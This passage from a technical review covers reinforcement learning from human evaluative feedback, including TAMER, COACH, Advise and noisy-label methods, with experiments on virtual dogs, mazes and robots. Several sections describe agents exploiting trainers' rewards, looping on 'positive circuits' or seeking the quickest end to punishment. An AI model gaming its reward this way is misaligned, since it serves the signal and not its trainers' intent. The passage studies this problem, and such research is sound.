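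In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues then tested whether people would change their feedback once a learner exploited it. In each of three versions of the experiment, 180 people trained a virtual dog or child over ten "days". Some learners maximised the sum of their rewards, while others treated each reward as a message that the action was correct. People taught the second kind the whole task. They taught the reward maximisers to stay on the path, but generally failed to teach them to go into the house.

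In simulations, the reward maximisers learned the task from a teacher program that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished detours. But human trainers did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path when a learner began to exploit those rewards. In the first version, they gave somewhat larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards.

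These results don't necessarily conflict with the maze experiment, where trainers gave relatively more punishment at high discount factors. Ho and colleagues compared feedback for the same correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared each trainer's totals. A robot that goes round in circles makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who judges every move by the same standard will punish it more overall. Some of the apparent adaptation in the maze may therefore reflect the robots' worse behaviour. But some people do seem to have changed their approach, such as the trainer who found that only punishment worked.

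### A task that never ends

If trainers don't remove the loops, the designer can change the task. One option is to make all feedback negative, so that every extra step adds a penalty and the agent learns to reach the goal quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good, and the trainer should be able to decide which endings are good. Instead, they removed the ending by returning the robot to the start whenever it reached the water, so reaching the goal no longer cut off its rewards.

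Suppose a generous trainer adds 1 to every signal, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. In a task that never ends, this adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the value of every course of action, so their ranking stays the same. If the task ends at the water, the shortest route gains only 19 discounted points, or about 17 in total, while going in circles forever gains 100.

Knox and Stone first reported the results of this version in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, with 20 to 23 trainers per discount factor. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest success rate of any group. The rates at lower discount factors were similar, with no significant differences among them. Even at γ = 1, which is generally unsuitable for endless tasks, 12 of 23 agents succeeded. Up to γ = 0.9, trainers who gave relatively more reward now tended to have more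 successful agents.

Agents with low and high discount factors did about equally well, so Knox and Stone tested what else the successful ones had learned. They first started each of these agents from each of ten cells off the shortest route, where it might never have received feedback. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the water from all ten cells, and agents with lower discount factors did worse. But how often agents visited these cells during training may also have varied with the discount factor, which could explain some of the difference.

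In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route two cells before the water. An agent that had learned only which move to make in each cell would get stuck, but one that had learned that the water was valuable could plan a detour. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents that had learned the original route reached the water, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. Some trainers had therefore taught their agents something about the goal itself, which an agent with γ = 0 cannot use to plan.

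### Planning only near the current position

VI-TAMER could recalculate the value of every state because the maze had only 30 cells. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested a variant called aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell, so it updates nearby cells often and distant ones rarely or never.

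With γ = 0.99 and a task that never ended, the median robot first reached the water after 250 steps with aVI-TAMER and 70 with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone think the trainers' generosity caused this too. All values start at 0, and mostly positive feedback raises the values of cells near the robot. Distant cells stay at 0 and look worse, so the robot remains where it has already received praise, and the trainer has no chance to approve of moves closer to the water. A designer could start unvisited cells at high values to encourage exploration, but the robot would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had already discouraged.

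Removing the ending didn't clearly improve aVI-TAMER's overall success, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. Among robots that completed the shortest route early on, 4 of 11 later went back to worse routes in the endless task, compared with 7 of 9 when the task ended at the water. This difference was not quite significant.

Knox and Stone also reran the frozen mountain car models with an endless task. Performance improved at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards, but it still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best average, at γ = 0.7, was about eight steps per attempt better than the average at γ = 0, which was not a significant difference.

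A final experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. When the task ended at either place, a trainer who gave only punishment would drive the robot into the pit, because that was the quickest way to stop being punished. Fourteen to sixteen people trained each type of agent at γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER again did much better when the task never ended. When the task did end, aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), perhaps because it was worse at finding positive circuits. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the virtual dogs, where the learners best at maximising reward were often the hardest to teach.

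Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors for current applications, where agents usually have to plan locally. They considered high discount factors more promising for research, because an agent that has learned the goal might eventually find a better solution than its trainer knows.

### Foresight or the trainer's own route

The success at γ = 0 fits the foresight assumption, but trainers could give the same feedback just by comparing each move with the one they would have made. They had steered the robot to the water themselves, so they already had a route to compare its moves with. Knox and Stone consider this a plausible rule of thumb and report that trainers' descriptions of their own strategies support it.

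A trainer who compares each move with a familiar route gives the same labels as one who foresees the move's consequences, if the route is good. If it isn't, the agent learns the trainer's mistakes. The maze experiment couldn't reveal such mistakes because every trainer had practised the task and could see the whole maze.

Positive circuits, loops on which an agent can keep accumulating approval, are a problem for the idea that trainers give approval as a reward to be added up. But they don't show whether "good" measures a move's long-run value or only marks it as the right move, because both kinds of approval can accumulate this way.

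The success at γ = 0.99 in the endless task is equally ambiguous. A trainer who gives +1 for every move on their preferred route and −1 for every other move makes that route the best way to collect approval, even if the trainer means each signal only as "right" or "wrong". The blocked-route test is more informative, because an agent could find a detour only if it knew something about the goal.

The way people rated single steps in the dog experiment is the clearest evidence against assuming foresight. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their feedback. Fifteen mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step along the path, including steps away from the house. Most of these 16 knew the goal, since 11 of them had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path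 first. But an agent with γ = 0 that treated their praise as labels would rate walking towards the house and away from it about equally, and could pace up and down the path without ever going in.

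## Feedback that depends on how the agent has been behaving

The consistency assumption fits a trainer who judges each action by itself, but a trainer may instead compare the action with what the agent usually does. The trainer might then praise a clumsy agent for a step that would be disappointing from a skilled one. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, and it violates the consistency assumption even if the trainer never makes a mistake.

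### The same step in three groups

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. People recruited online had to teach it to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task from earlier training, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

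After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at 0. Each person watched three walks. The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance, so the feedback did not change what it did. On the third walk, every dog behaved like an alright dog, so everyone rated the same first step and the groups differed only in what they had come to expect.

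| Group | First two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 |

These are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, two-sided for the steady group and one-sided for the others. The improving group also differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), but those two did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but the means, standard deviations and test results suggest roughly 15 to 20 per group.

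A supervised learner that pooled the three groups' labels would predict about −6, which hides one group's tendency to approve of the step. Collecting more labels would not help, because the average depends on how much of the training took place while the dog was still performing badly. Asking one trainer repeatedly has the same problem if the dog's behaviour changes in between.

However, the ratings don't exactly follow the size of the improvement. The steady group gave the lowest average rating, possibly because its members had already watched the dog take the long route twice and ignore their feedback. If people had only compared the step with the dog's earlier behaviour, the steady group should have rated it near 0 and the degrading group should have been the harshest.

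### Rewards for what the agent should do next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen with about 10,000 states. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up rewards. Some of the rewards people gave referred to actions that Sophie had not taken yet.

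Trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. They could click on an object to show that a reward was about it, although the algorithm ignored this information. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but eight people gave fewer than half of the rewards they tied to objects to the one Sophie had last used. Many said in interviews that they were pointing out what to use next.

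The clearest sign of this was that 15 of the 18 trainers gave a reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. That situation is not an achievement in any correct sequence of steps, so the trainers could only have meant "pick this up".

The trainers also adapted to Sophie. The number of rewards they gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to become less frequent. People said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference.

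### Why an action can earn praise first and blame later

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's signal is best read as an estimate of the action's advantage over the average result of the agent's current policy. As the policy improves, that average rises and every action's advantage changes.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's hallway has a third exit. Going straight on (S) leads to a bedroom with 5 grams of dust and nothing beyond. Turning left (L) is still worth 9 grams because of the kitchen, and turning right (R) is worth 2.

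| What the robot usually does | Advantage of L | Advantage of S | Advantage of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always turns right | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Picks each exit equally often | 3.7 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| Nearly always turns left | 0 | −4 | −7 |

If turning left is the best action and turning right the worst, a trainer praises a robot for going straight when it usually turns right, but criticises it for going straight once it usually turns left. Praise for turning left shrinks to 0 as the robot adopts the habit. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show that both patterns occur whenever a state has a best, a middling and a worst action. They note that animal trainers deliberately use both patterns, and also give stronger signals for larger changes in behaviour. Fading praise saves the trainer effort, and praise for a middling action guides a learner that is still far from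 the best action.

Within each row, L ranks above S and S above R, so a learner that always had up-to-date labels would choose correctly. The learner can go wrong when it compares labels from different times, as it can with a trainer who becomes stricter. A supervised learner that remembers the early 3 for S and then learns that L now earns 0 will switch to S. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that TAMER should cope with advantage feedback if it can learn the changing labels fast enough, but it had difficulty doing so in their simulated grid world.

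### Labels with signed weights

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) for feedback that depends on how the agent has been behaving. A different method for learning from corrections has the same acronym.

An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The *actor* is a policy with adjustable numbers, θ, called parameters. The *critic* estimates how valuable each state is. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. If the critic's values are correct, this equals the action's advantage on average. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's signal f instead:

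Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), gives the rate at which that probability changes with each parameter. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for how often the agent takes the action. For example, if a robot turns right nine times out of ten, its trainer has nine times as many chances to comment on R as on L.

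The division also has a simple mathematical meaning. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so

∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) = ∇ log π(s, a)

and the update becomes

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(s, a)

As Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) write the rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, f = 1 gives the standard supervised update for teaching a program to predict the correct action in a state, with the agent's own action as the label. With f = 4, the example counts four times as much. With f = −1, the update reverses the step, moving the program away from the label. COACH is therefore supervised learning with signed weights, except that the agent's behaviour determines which examples the trainer sees and may also influence the weights.

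Suppose the original two-exit robot has one parameter for L and one for R, and turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which makes an action more likely the higher its parameter. Both parameters start at 0, so the robot turns left half the time. With α = 0.1, a "good" after L raises the parameter for L by 0.05 and lowers the one for R by 0.05, so the probability of L rises to 52.5%. A "bad" after R has the same effect. Once the robot turns left 90% of the time, another "good" after L moves each parameter by only 0.01.

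### What the trainer has to know

The convergence result for COACH rests on a theorem about policy gradients by Sutton and colleagues. It requires the trainer's average signal for an action to equal

Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the action's value under the agent's current policy and v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in the state. With suitable step sizes, the policy then converges to a local optimum, where small changes no longer improve it. Setting v(s) to the policy's average value gives the advantage. Other choices work too, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1. A bonus added to every signal in a state pushes all the actions up equally, and the pushes cancel on average.

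MacGlashan and colleagues say the trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent and see its policy to give such signals exactly. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching the agent. But the trainer also has to know what the action will lead to. For a robot that chooses between L and R by tossing a coin, L has an advantage of 3.5 only because of the dust in the kitchen. A trainer who considers only the immediate dust compares 0 grams for L and 2 grams for R with their average of 1, and so gives L −1 and R +1. COACH then trains the robot to turn right.

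COACH therefore drops the consistency assumption but keeps a more demanding form of the foresight assumption, in which the trainer has to foresee what the agent will do with its present skills. To meet this condition exactly, a trainer would have to discourage an untrained robot from turning left until it had learned to clean the kitchen. Praising the turn from the start could work well, but the convergence result doesn't cover it.

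Eligibility traces can reduce the need for foresight. COACH keeps a running total of the gradients from recent steps, shrinking earlier gradients by a factor λ at each step, and applies each feedback signal to the whole total. Praise for cleaning the kitchen therefore also strengthens the left turn that led there. Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, doesn't shrink old gradients and multiplies a signal at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges both with advantage feedback and with feedback about immediate effects alone. A short-sighted trainer can therefore teach the robot to turn left, but only if they are still there to praise it when it cleans the kitchen.

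Adding up true advantages doesn't create positive circuits, because under the agent's own policy the later advantages average 0.

The original COACH leaves out the factor γᵗ, so it doesn't discount later rewards correctly. Shah and colleagues give an example in which one route earns 4 and then 10, while another earns 10 immediately. The first route is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH always chooses it because it behaves as if γ were 1.

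### Three learners and three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on an 8-by-5 grid, where the agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells to reach a goal. One simulated trainer gave only the task's rewards. Another gave +1 for each move that matched an optimal policy, and a third gave each move's exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times.

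| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace |
| Approval of each correct move | Did poorly because of positive circuits | Did best | Did nearly as well as TAMER |
| Advantage under the current policy | Failed in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

COACH depends heavily on the trainer's foresight, as its result with task rewards shows. A reward at the goal couldn't influence the earlier moves without an eligibility trace. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, although more slowly than Q-learning.

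The failure rate for TAMER may not apply to the original algorithm, because this comparison used a simplified version. That version added a fraction of each signal to a running total, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the signal. Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the comparison can't show which kind people give.

### How praise made a robot unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers gave signals of −1, +1 or +4 with a game controller. COACH credited each signal to actions taken about 0.2 seconds or more before it. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every half second going back in time. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve.

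The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes:

- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- turning away from a distant ball and backing away from a near one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer taught in stages. For example, to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it there, and finally gave +4 for the whole approach. TAMER could not credit such a long stretch of behaviour.

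TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons. To show why, the researchers taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward.

The reward had lowered TAMER's prediction. Suppose that after the rapid presses, TAMER predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single press is a label of 1, so TAMER reduces its prediction for staying, and if that falls below 3, the robot drives. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal strengthens the action. A trainer who gives less praise as the agent improves could unintentionally cause the same failure in TAMER.

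The demonstration shows that this failure can happen, but not how often ordinary trainers would cause it. The only trainer was a researcher who deliberately used the techniques COACH was designed to support. A trainer who always pressed "good" with the same strength would be less likely to run into this problem.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to agents that use a neural network to choose actions from raw images. Their version, Deep COACH, learned two tasks in Minecraft: walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred signals of +1 or −1.

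To learn from so few signals, Deep COACH stores short stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a feedback signal, and trains on them repeatedly. It also discourages the network from assigning too high a probability to any one action, so that a few signals can visibly change what the agent does. The original COACH lacked this safeguard, and its agent sometimes favored one action so strongly that feedback could no longer change its behavior.

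Reusing old comments partly restores the consistency assumption. Deep COACH adjusts for how much more or less likely the stored action has become, but the comment may be out of date too. If a trainer praised the robot for going straight back when it usually turned right, replaying that praise later rewards an action the trainer would now discourage. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses after some updates from stored data, although they attribute them to the network's tendency to forget.

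In the walking task, Deep COACH and a neural-network version of TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently. In the patrol task, Deep COACH circled the room more steadily than TAMER. Its trainers gave less feedback as it improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign of policy-dependence. But trainers with a fixed standard who mostly punish mistakes would also give less feedback as the agent made fewer of them. Feedback to the TAMER agent declined too. The trainers were two of the researchers, and most of their early signals were negative. In Sophie's kitchen, by contrast, 69.8% of rewards were positive on average.

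### Which reading fits people best

Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of the field still relies on the 2017 work for the view that trainers' feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward. Later experiments better support the claim that feedback is unlike a reward than the claim that it is like an advantage. Ho and colleagues modelled rewards as messages by comparing each action with a fixed target policy, leaving out the learner's current habits. Their trainers also steadily praised steps along the path, which fits the advantage view poorly because praise should then fade for habitual steps. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, teachers who could only praise or criticise a learner's choices again tended to structure their feedback as communication.

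Other evidence supports an advantage with a fixed baseline. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between pairs of short clips from a grid world. *Regret*, the total shortfall from the best available actions, predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards within each clip. The paper illustrates the difference with two cars, one speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward because it has not hit anything yet, but the second has less regret.

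In the hallway, regret always corresponds to the last row of the table of advantages, whatever the robot usually does. Labels based on regret would satisfy the consistency assumption, provided the trainer can recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues say this is less likely where people have less expertise. Their participants compared finished clips and had no learner to encourage, so the study can't rule out that people shift their baseline when they train a live agent. Instructions may also matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and redesigning the interface so that their choices fit whichever model the learning algorithm assumes.

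*Pref-GUIDE* uses ratings from 50 people who each guided agents live in three games, for five or ten minutes per game. In two of the games especially, similar stretches of behaviour received very different ratings. The researchers take this as evidence that people's expectations shift during training. But their plots don't show when people gave the ratings, so careless rating could produce the same pattern.

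Having people rate the same item twice can help distinguish a shift in their standards from a real change in what they are judging. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), human raters scored AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, along with one unchanged control idea. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the control idea gained 0.44, so the higher scores didn't show that the AI ideas had improved.

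## Estimating how often the trainer is wrong

An agent that knows how often its trainer makes mistakes can decide how much weight to give each piece of feedback. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, bases a method called Advise on this idea. Advise treats each piece of feedback as a judgment about whether an action was right, and it describes the trainer by a single number, C, the probability that a judgment is correct.

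Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer "knows the right answer" and that mistakes occur in conveying it to the agent. C therefore covers slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but not failing to foresee an action's consequences.

### From votes to a probability

Suppose a trainer has judged the same action in the same state several times, with n votes of "right" and m votes of "wrong". If the action is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of these votes is Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If the action is bad, the two probabilities change places and the result is (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. Before any votes come in, Advise considers "good" and "bad" equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

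P(good) = Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ / [Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ + (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ]

Dividing the top and bottom by Cᵐ(1 − C)ᵐ leaves

P(good) = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

where D = n − m is the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8 and D = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Ten "right" votes and eight "wrong" ones give the same answer, because only the difference counts. With C = 0.5 the votes carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. With C = 0.2, two "right" votes lower it to 0.06, so a trainer who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, provided the agent knows C.

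In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state, so a vote for one action counts against all the others. If the robot vacuum in the hallway gets two votes for turning left (L) and no votes on turning right (R), L gets 94% of the probability and R gets 6%. Without this assumption, R would stay at 0.5 because nobody has voted on it, and L's share would be only 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.5), or 65%.

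Unlike TAMER, Advise also learns from the task's own reward. The agent uses a form of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. It draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives a probability that each action is best. It then multiplies this probability by the one from the votes and rescales the results to add up to 1.

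For example, if the robot's experience gives L a probability of 30% and R 70%, and the votes give L 94% and R 6%, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for L and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for R. The robot therefore turns left 87% of the time. As it gains experience, its own probabilities become more extreme and can outweigh the votes.

### Two arcade games

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man, with two food pellets and a ghost on a 5-by-5 grid, and Frogger, with two cars and two water hazards on a 4-by-4 grid. A person marked the best action in every state by hand. A simulated trainer voted according to these marks, with random errors at a chosen rate. If several actions were equally good, the researchers added a small penalty to all but one of them, so that each state had only one best action.

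They compared Advise with three methods that first convert each vote into points. Reward Shaping adds the points to the task's reward. Action Biasing adds them to the action's estimated value, but only when the agent is choosing what to do. With Control Sharing, the agent sometimes takes the trainer's favourite action and otherwise follows its own policy. The scores below give the total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum, relative to the same agent without a trainer, so 0 means the votes made no difference.

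| Votes | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| On every action, always correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

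The trainer commented on only one action in ten in one harder setting and was right only 55% of the time in another. Across the two, Advise scored between −0.01 and 0.21, while Control Sharing scored as low as −2.87.

Advise had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the true value of C. The researchers tuned the other methods for perfect votes and kept those settings throughout, though they acknowledge that different settings might have helped with poorer votes. But C describes only the trainer, so it doesn't need retuning when the task changes. In a larger version of Frogger with four cars, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three methods had almost no effect with their old settings.

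Setting C too low can waste good advice. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned hardly any faster than without a trainer. Assuming 1.0 worked better than assuming the true value in both games, although Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse policy, especially when votes are rare.

In later work, the agent estimates C during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extended Advise to several trainers of unknown reliability, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* developed this further. Starting from its own experience, the agent alternates between estimating which action is best in each state and estimating how often each trainer is right. In a Pac-Man test, agents that always assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents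 that estimated C did well at every true value tested, though not quite as well as agents that started with the correct value.

The same project has the agent ask trainers about the actions it is least sure of. It was tested in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time and made their errors at random. With this method, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range for 88.6% of training, compared with 60.6% without trainers.

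### What the reviewers asked

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Advise, one reviewer pointed out that the first formula treats each action's votes separately, while the version for one best action lets votes on one action change the probability of another. Another reviewer thought it too strong to assume that people know only one good action. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise works under either assumption. If a trainer approves of two actions, the one-best version still comes to favour both over the bad ones, but more slowly.

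The second reviewer also worried about trainers who deliberately raise their standards, because their early rewards are not random errors. An experimenter teaching a rat to pull a chain, for example, first rewards it just for going near. Griffith and colleagues answered that the votes mainly guide the agent's exploration, and that the task's reward determines what it does once the votes stop. This is a reasonable defence of Advise, but it doesn't apply to a method that learns only from the votes.

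### Votes from people, and their silence

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and judged a practice video. They then watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves. The researchers trained new agents on each person's feedback, assuming C was 0.7, and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 games.

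| Source of the votes | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer, but people did better. The simulated trainer followed one winning strategy and voted against any move that departed from it, including moves that would also have won. People could approve of several good strategies. Votes based on the assumption of one best action can therefore do harm even if the trainer never makes a mistake.

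The volunteers gave no vote on about 30% of moves. TAMER ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better when they counted silence as a vote of "good", even when the votes came from people told that the agent would take silence to mean "bad". People may naturally stay silent when things are going well. Those asked to do so deliberately gave less useful votes, perhaps because the request confused them.

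Another explanation is that the moves in the videos were better than random, so even without any votes, an agent that counted every recorded move as good did better than one that counted every move as bad. Counting silence as approval might do harm if the trainer were watching a weak player.

The experiment shows that people's votes can help an agent that also receives a reward. The researchers chose the figure of 70% for how often people are right, rather than measuring it. They also note that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge the same move again. Advise doesn't account for this, because it multiplies the probabilities of the votes as if every mistake were independent.

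### Nine slips and one blind spot

If nine trainers vote on an action and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that every trainer sees the right answer in 70% of situations, and every trainer misses the same later consequence in the other 30%. Each trainer is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time too, however many trainers vote.

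The votes also look more convincing than before. When all nine trainers make the same mistake, Advise with C = 0.7 calculates

0.7⁹ / (0.7⁹ + 0.3⁹) = 0.9995

and is more than 99.9% sure of the wrong action.

In the hallway, nine trainers who never think of the dust in the kitchen all approve of R. If the robot has no preference of its own yet, it turns left only about once in 2,050 visits, so it rarely has a chance to discover the kitchen. To turn left more often than right, its own experience would have to favour L by more than 2,050 to 1. Each further wrong vote multiplies that figure by 7/3. The robot can still learn to prefer left eventually because it receives a reward for dust, whereas a robot that learned only from votes could not.

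Agreement between trainers can't reveal a mistake they all share. Nine excellent trainers would also give nine identical votes, so a method that judged reliability by agreement alone would raise its estimate of C. *Active Query Selection* also uses the agent's own experience, which could in principle expose a shared mistake, but its experiments didn't test this because the simulated trainers never shared one.

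### When more labels are enough

Research on supervised learning explains more exactly which errors extra labels can overcome. The standard result for random errors comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Let p be the probability that a good action gets the label "bad", and q the probability that a bad action gets the label "good". A learner normally tries to minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss for each label with a corrected one:

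- for a label of "good", [(1 − q) × loss(good) − p × loss(bad)] / (1 − p − q)
- for a label of "bad", [(1 − p) × loss(bad) − q × loss(good)] / (1 − p − q)

Here loss(good) is the loss that the learner's prediction would have if the label were "good", and loss(bad) the loss if it were "bad".

Suppose a trainer mislabels one in five good actions and one in five bad ones, so p = q = 0.2, and a learner correctly predicts "good" for a good action. With perfect labels, the loss would be 0 for this prediction and 1 for a wrong one. When the trainer's label is "good", the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.6 = −1/3. When the label is "bad", it is (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0) / 0.6 = 4/3. The trainer gives the first label 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0, the same as with perfect labels.

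Natarajan and colleagues proved that a learner trained this way does nearly as well on the true labels as the best rule available to it, and that the gap shrinks as it gets more labels. On an artificial data set with 40% of the labels flipped, their methods were more than 88% accurate.

The correction matters most when the two error rates differ. A polite trainer, for example, might call 40% of bad actions good but only 10% of good actions bad. If the learner can't tell certain good and bad actions apart and gives them all their most common label, it will label the whole group good whenever more than 20% of the actions in it are good. The corrected loss moves this threshold back to 50%.

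The proof requires each flip to be independent, with a probability that depends only on whether the action is truly good or bad. The two flip rates must sum to less than 1. The learner also has to know them, although in practice the researchers chose the settings by checking performance on held-out data. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents that operate computers. An automatic judge decides whether the agent finished each task, and training treats its verdict as a reward that is wrong at some rate.

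Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) relaxed one of these conditions in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* by letting the error rate vary from case to case. If the rate doesn't depend on the true label and stays below one half in every case, a learner that becomes as accurate as possible on the noisy labels is also as accurate as possible on the true ones.

Menon and colleagues bound the learner's excess error at 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where ρ is the trainer's highest error rate across all cases. This factor is 5 when ρ is 40% and 50 when ρ is 49%. The bound holds only when ρ is below 50%, so it doesn't cover trainers who overlook the kitchen, because they are wrong in the hallway every time.

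### Filtering out suspicious labels

An agent with few labels can't rely on random errors averaging out. Li, Das and Taylor (2024) showed this with Deep COACH in Cart Pole, a task of balancing a rod on a moving cart. Deep COACH could learn from signals that were wrong 40% of the time if the supply was unlimited, but with a limited supply its performance deteriorated badly and it even lost what it had learned.

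Their method, CANDERE-COACH, tries to find the wrong signals and repair them. It first trains a *classifier*, a program that predicts whether the trainer will approve of an action, on a small set of signals without errors. In most of the Cart Pole tests, about 30 to 40 examples were enough. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of stored signals and compare each one with the classifier's prediction.
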